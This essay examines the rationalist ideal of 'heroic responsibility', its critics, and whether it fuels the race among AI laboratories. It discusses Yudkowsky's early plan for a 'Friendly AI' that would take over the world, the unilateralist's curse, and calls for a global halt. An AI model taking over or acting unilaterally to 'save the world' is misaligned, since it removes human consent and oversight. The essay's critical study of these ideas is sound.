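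On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, a commenter on the post *taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process* called the idea's track record "quite bad", but admitted to often thinking that way too. One complaint was that people predictably take on more than they can manage. A reply pointed to cases of moral courage that had turned out well and saw no strong evidence that the harm outweighed the good. Neither side had counted cases. People who write about an idea on a forum are likely to be the ones it affected most, so we can't judge from their stories how common either experience is.

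One way to limit the burden is to ask for help. *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the rationalists' winter gathering, the Secular Solstice, supports heroic responsibility but asks people to check whether anyone else will step up before they take on the world's problems alone. It contrasts this with school group projects, in which one person ends up doing everything. In a later essay in praise of sidekicks, Dixon-Luinenburg wrote that she disliked hearing that she owed it to the world to become ambitious, and pointed out that Frodo needed Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*. Yudkowsky endorsed the essay and apologised.

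### Choosing a problem

The other limit is on how many problems a person takes on. Wentworth wrote that if nobody else is going to solve a problem, it is his job to make sure it gets solved. A commenter replied that countless problems fit that description and they can't all be his job. Others answered that people choose which problems to take on. An owner can take heroic responsibility for a dealership without taking it for the whole world, and someone who declines a problem hasn't failed at anything.

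This is sensible, but it gives up much of the claim about responsibility. If people may choose which problems to take on, seeing a problem doesn't make them responsible for it, and they need some other reason to pick one over another. Heroic responsibility also doesn't supply a good goal. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025) points out that a James Bond villain who builds a criminal empire has taken heroic responsibility too.

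In the 2014 discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of a problem he had chosen because he loved someone. His partner had seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter, so she was spending the northern winter in Chile. He had also ordered 25 cheap LED spotlights to turn her ceiling into an artificial sky for her return. He doubted that he would have done either without his "strange concept of responsibility", since most people with the condition try a standard light box and give up if it isn't enough. He added that nobody can make this kind of effort for everyone. A reader with the same condition replied that a sleep researcher at a leading university had suggested painting the ceiling light blue, and that this had basically cured it at very little cost.

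## Has the motto helped or harmed work on AI risk?

Yudkowsky chose to spend his career on artificial intelligence. In 1997, while still a teenager, he was drawing up proposals for a machine with general intelligence. He writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he looked back at them in late 2002 and realised that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him and everyone else.

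Yudkowsky had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had thought of the future as indestructible. He assumed that if humanity lasted long enough to build superintelligent machines, they would be too clever to go wrong. He finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science and was a nice person. Recognizing that nothing guaranteed a good outcome made him stop, and he concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he knew it was safe. Saying so lowered his status among AI researchers, who respected people who had written code or at least had a start-up that planned to write some once it was funded.

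Other researchers argued that anyone who slowed down for safety would lose to people who didn't care about it. Yudkowsky suspected that these researchers could vividly imagine a rival getting the headlines, but not their own mistake killing six billion people. He wrote that nature was not grading him "on a curve", so even the best project in the world might not be good enough.

In the comments, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that making an AI safe would probably take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to finish first. He also thought that people without a concrete design would miss important safety issues. Another reader answered that there was no point in building AI faster unless you knew that your plan would have a good outcome. Two years later Legg co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

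The same outlook can also motivate people to act. Nate Soares was a programmer at Google when he wrote *On saving the world* (2014), and the next year he became executive director of Yudkowsky's institute. At eight, he had asked his priest what he could do for the Lord, and was puzzled that adults who believed they had God's instructions did so little to follow them. At fourteen, he learned how the US government works. He had assumed that very clever people at the top kept everything in order, but he found loopholes a child could abuse. So he decided to save the world, though he expected to fail. He reasoned that if one person has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, a million people should try.

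Soares doesn't do the sum, but it comes out well for him. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

He then spent about nine years on what he later judged to be the wrong problem. He tried to design an ideal system of government, had no way to test his ideas, and kept calling them perfect until he found the fatal flaw. He burned out for a year. When he read Yudkowsky's essays, he realized he had never considered human extinction, and after many months of checking he came to agree with the institute in July 2013. One reader commented that, before communism had been tried, they would have bet their own time and effort on it. The reader preferred small tasks that couldn't get lots of people killed.

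Neither man got any of this from the Latin motto. Yudkowsky wrote his essay three years before the verse, and Soares had made up his mind before the novel existed. People who argue about AI risk usually discuss heroic responsibility, or the general attitude that nobody else will handle the problem, and rarely quote "nihil supernum". For example, *path to victory*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies that attitude to the AI safety community itself. It argues that no central authority will draw up a plan and divide the tasks, and that having one would probably make things worse, so the community has to rely on people who are willing and able to take heroic responsibility to keep anything vital from being missed. Most of the evidence about whether the motto helps or harms is therefore about these broader ideas.

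### Are the laboratories run by would-be heroes?

In 2025 Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, made the most serious accusation against the stance. Dai argued on LessWrong that heroic responsibility was helping to drive several companies to race towards superintelligence. Dai said they were forcing it on humanity without its consent, and that each thought or said this was justified because it was trying to save the world. Dai allowed that the companies might have got the attitude from somewhere other than Yudkowsky's writing.

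One can easily construct similar reasoning from the published writing of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "inevitable" and calls it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for it, which is close to the claim about authorities. Anyone who accepts both points, and thinks they would be more careful than their rivals, has a reason to build powerful AI themselves. But a climate reporter at The New Republic likens Amodei's warnings to those of fossil fuel companies, which also began to sound like worried scientists once politicians seemed to be taking the scientists seriously.

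A commenter on Dai's thread likewise doubted that the people running the laboratories were taking responsibility for the world. The commenter's impression was that Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wanted global influence instead. As signs that someone wants to solve a problem, the commenter listed turning down money and prestige that don't help with it and keeping going long after most people would give up. The signs of wanting power were switching causes as fashions change and getting along with whoever has the power one is after.

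The commenter's models were James Watt, who improved the steam engine, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a missile alarm to be false. Petrov could affect only one thing, so nobody had much to gain by manipulating him, whereas billionaires can do almost anything with their money and so attract people who want to influence how they spend it.

Dai asked whether the difference mattered if power corrupts most people whatever they first intended. The commenter denied that power does this. But the accusation doesn't depend on who is right, because Dai's complaint covered leaders who merely say they are saving the world. Cynics and believers can both use the excuse, and a public that admires heroic responsibility will find it harder to object to either.

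The commenter's better point was that a founder who comes to believe their AI company is harming the world can't simply shut it down. The founder can either spend years trying to redirect it or leave and let somebody else take over. By Harry's standard, the founder would still be responsible for an outcome that perhaps no founder could change.

Yudkowsky and Soares favour another explanation of the race. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of their 2025 book, they point to clever people who fooled themselves about danger. Thomas Midgley insisted that leaded petrol was safe and gave himself lead poisoning, and Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury while practising alchemy. This is compatible with Dai's account. Dai thought it irresponsible to spread heroic responsibility among people who can't easily overcome their biases, though it might be fine if they could.

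### Yudkowsky's own plan

Yudkowsky's own plans make heroic responsibility harder to defend. Dai pointed out that Yudkowsky, who invented the idea, was also the first to propose building a "Friendly AI" that would take over the world and make it safe. If the idea was sound and its author misapplied it, someone should find out what went wrong before teaching it to more people. The other commenter answered that building an AI didn't look like a route to power then, because nobody expected it to bring billions of dollars and enormous prestige. That may clear Yudkowsky of wanting power for himself, but the plan would still have imposed one group's AI on everyone.

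In a separate discussion, a longtime participant in the field said that one of Yudkowsky's lasting bad influences on it was the race to build a friendly AI first, but added that Yudkowsky was now trying hard to change this. Another suspected that some company leaders still had this plan in mind. A third defended the plan, saying people should try to build a safe AI first while also trying to ban unsafe ones.

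This accusation is more specific than the one against the motto, because "build it before somebody worse does" is an instruction a company can follow, while "nobody will save us" is not. The 2008 essay shows that believing nobody will save us can also lead a person to wait. Yudkowsky responded by putting off writing any code, though he still intended to build an AI eventually.

### The limits he set

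Defenders also reply that heroic responsibility, as Yudkowsky means it, never licensed people to do whatever it takes. Two weeks after the essay about his folly, he published *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argued that revolutionaries often start out sincerely believing they are better than the corrupt people in charge, but become corrupt themselves without planning to. In his view, people evolved to feel that they are seizing power for everyone's good, even though they will use it for their own, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

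So a person who concludes that a terrible act would be for the best should distrust the reasoning that led there. Yudkowsky described humans as running on "corrupted hardware", and said that he kept to the prohibitions that let people live in peace. He did not, for example, steal from banks to fund his altruistic projects. A character in his later fiction has a moral code that is "not for sale at the price point of failure".

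The example about banks looks apt now that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX has collapsed, in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known donor in the effective altruism movement, had used customers' money, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In the comments on *taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, one participant condemned FTX as reckless and unethical but thought the movement's main organisations badly lacked FTX's urgency and world-scale ambition. Another replied that this was why they didn't want to encourage heroic responsibility, and that they would say so even without FTX. Nobody has shown that Yudkowsky's motto caused the fraud. Bankman-Fried could have used ordinary consequentialism to justify taking large risks with other people's money, or he could have acted without any justification.

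Yudkowsky's writing on ends and means does forbid such a fraud. But Harry's speech is much better known, and readers who meet only the speech will learn the duty but not its limits. One participant in Dai's thread worried about people who hear "work hard" and think of violence, and mentioned the Zizians, a small group some of whose members have been charged with murder in the US. The participant said somebody on another forum had asked days earlier why people who think AI is harmful don't support terrorists.

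The limits also do little about the race. Founding a laboratory is legal and breaks no prohibition on lying, stealing or killing, unless one already agrees that the laboratory is likely to kill people. Yudkowsky also did not apply the limits to machines, since he included "among humans" in the title and thought that an AI need not inherit our corruption. A reader asked how it could avoid doing so if corrupted humans wrote the program. Yudkowsky's rule against stepping on ground that might be mined would stop a laboratory if its leaders accepted it.

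### When many people act alone

Even people who follow the rules can do great harm if they take heroic responsibility for the wrong aim. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* compares Martin Luther King, who could have decided that he was just one minister in one church, with Osama bin Laden, who could have decided that global jihad was somebody else's job, but both took responsibility themselves. A reader replied that trying hard to do right is still a sign of moral strength, which may be true but doesn't help the people whom a mistaken hero harms.

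The problem grows as more people take heroic responsibility. In 2012, LessWrong commenter cousin_it pointed out that if many people took heroic responsibility for their own values, a few with destructive values could ruin things for everyone, because destroying is easier than helping. Benjamin Ross Hoffman's essay *Against responsibility*, which LessWrong lists under the same topic, was published in 2017, so doubts of this kind predate the current race. Dai extended cousin_it's point to people whose values are fine but whose beliefs are biased.

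Suppose ten laboratories can each take some dangerous step, such as releasing a model that anyone could use to make a weapon. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the step is safe, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

None of the ten is especially reckless, and nine can do everything right without preventing the disaster. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If the step instead required six of the ten to agree, the chance of disaster would fall to about one in 7,000. Real laboratories read the same papers and hire one another's staff, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which would make a vote less helpful. If all ten always erred together, the risk would be 10% with or without a vote.

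Soares's calculation has the same form. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world and the same chance of wrecking it, there is a good chance that someone will save it and an equal chance that someone will wreck it. The successes and failures don't cancel out, because one catastrophe is enough to wreck the world, while anyone who saves it must then keep it safe from everyone still trying.

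A vote blocks good ideas as thoroughly as bad ones. If only one minister in ten had seen the point of a national civil rights movement, a committee of ministers would almost never have started one. If King was wrong about one march, he could call off the next, and opponents could argue with him in the meantime. Acting alone is therefore much easier to justify for him than for a laboratory that may be unable to recover from its first serious error.

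Dai preferred to limit the damage with existing institutions, such as boards, informed consent and the separation of powers. Dai thought heroic responsibility weakens these because it implies that people should ignore a board or a judge if the job requires it. Dai gave the example of Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed in November 2023. If Altman believed the board was interfering with his mission, heroic responsibility would seem to oblige him to fight back. A defender replied that any founder would fight, and that heroic responsibility requires people to win honestly.

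Another participant suggested adding a rule that heroes must not do anything that some notable group would consider very harmful, and doubted that existing institutions made much difference in this case. Dai called the extra rule untried and possibly unworkable. The events at OpenAI give some support to both of them, since the board had the formal power to remove Altman but its decision lasted less than a week.

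Someone else in the thread parodied Dai's position as the belief that all these would-be heroes are going to doom us, so it's up to me to take a stand against the fools. A company might use the same reasoning to talk itself into joining the AI race.

### Asking governments to stop it

Yudkowsky and Soares once wanted a careful team to build superintelligence first, but their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to its development, which only governments could enforce. Their institute says in *The Problem* that the speed of AI progress has caught governments "flat-footed" but that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could still avert catastrophe.

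Campaigning for a treaty can fit the motto, even though it looks like an appeal to the higher authority that the motto says isn't there. The claim about authorities doesn't rule out prompting them to act, and campaigning until governments sign and enforce a treaty would meet Harry's standard, just as reporting the bullies and following up would. A treaty also suits the case of the ten laboratories, where nine can't protect anyone by holding back and only a rule that binds all ten would work.

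It is unclear whether people who think so little of governments can expect them to manage a worldwide halt to AI development. At fourteen, Soares thought the American government was a monstrosity, and a halt would need officials in rival countries to monitor one another's computing centres for years. One pessimist on LessWrong has believed since the early 1990s that no pause long enough to be useful is feasible. But governments did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so a low opinion of governments in general doesn't settle what they can do about one well-defined danger.

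Some campaigners have simply asked people in authority to act. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes how the campaign group ControlAI reaches the public through advertisements and politicians through cold emails, then explains the danger to those who respond. Colleagues had advised the group to talk about current issues instead. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign on binding regulation and the risk of extinction. They haven't passed a law, but their support counts against the belief that nobody in authority will listen.

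By late 2026 governments had not agreed to a halt. The United States was still pursuing dominance in AI, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, though President Trump had accepted some regulation and on 2 June issued an executive order responding to security concerns about the most powerful systems. Some of the pressure came from industry employees, who had petitioned for a slower pace. On a visit to Congress, Altman called the petition "very important" and said he was open to compulsory testing of models before release, according to reporters' notes collected in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Asked whether he would discuss deceleration with the White House, Altman said they had talked about the need to "pace" development, but that he wouldn't use that word.
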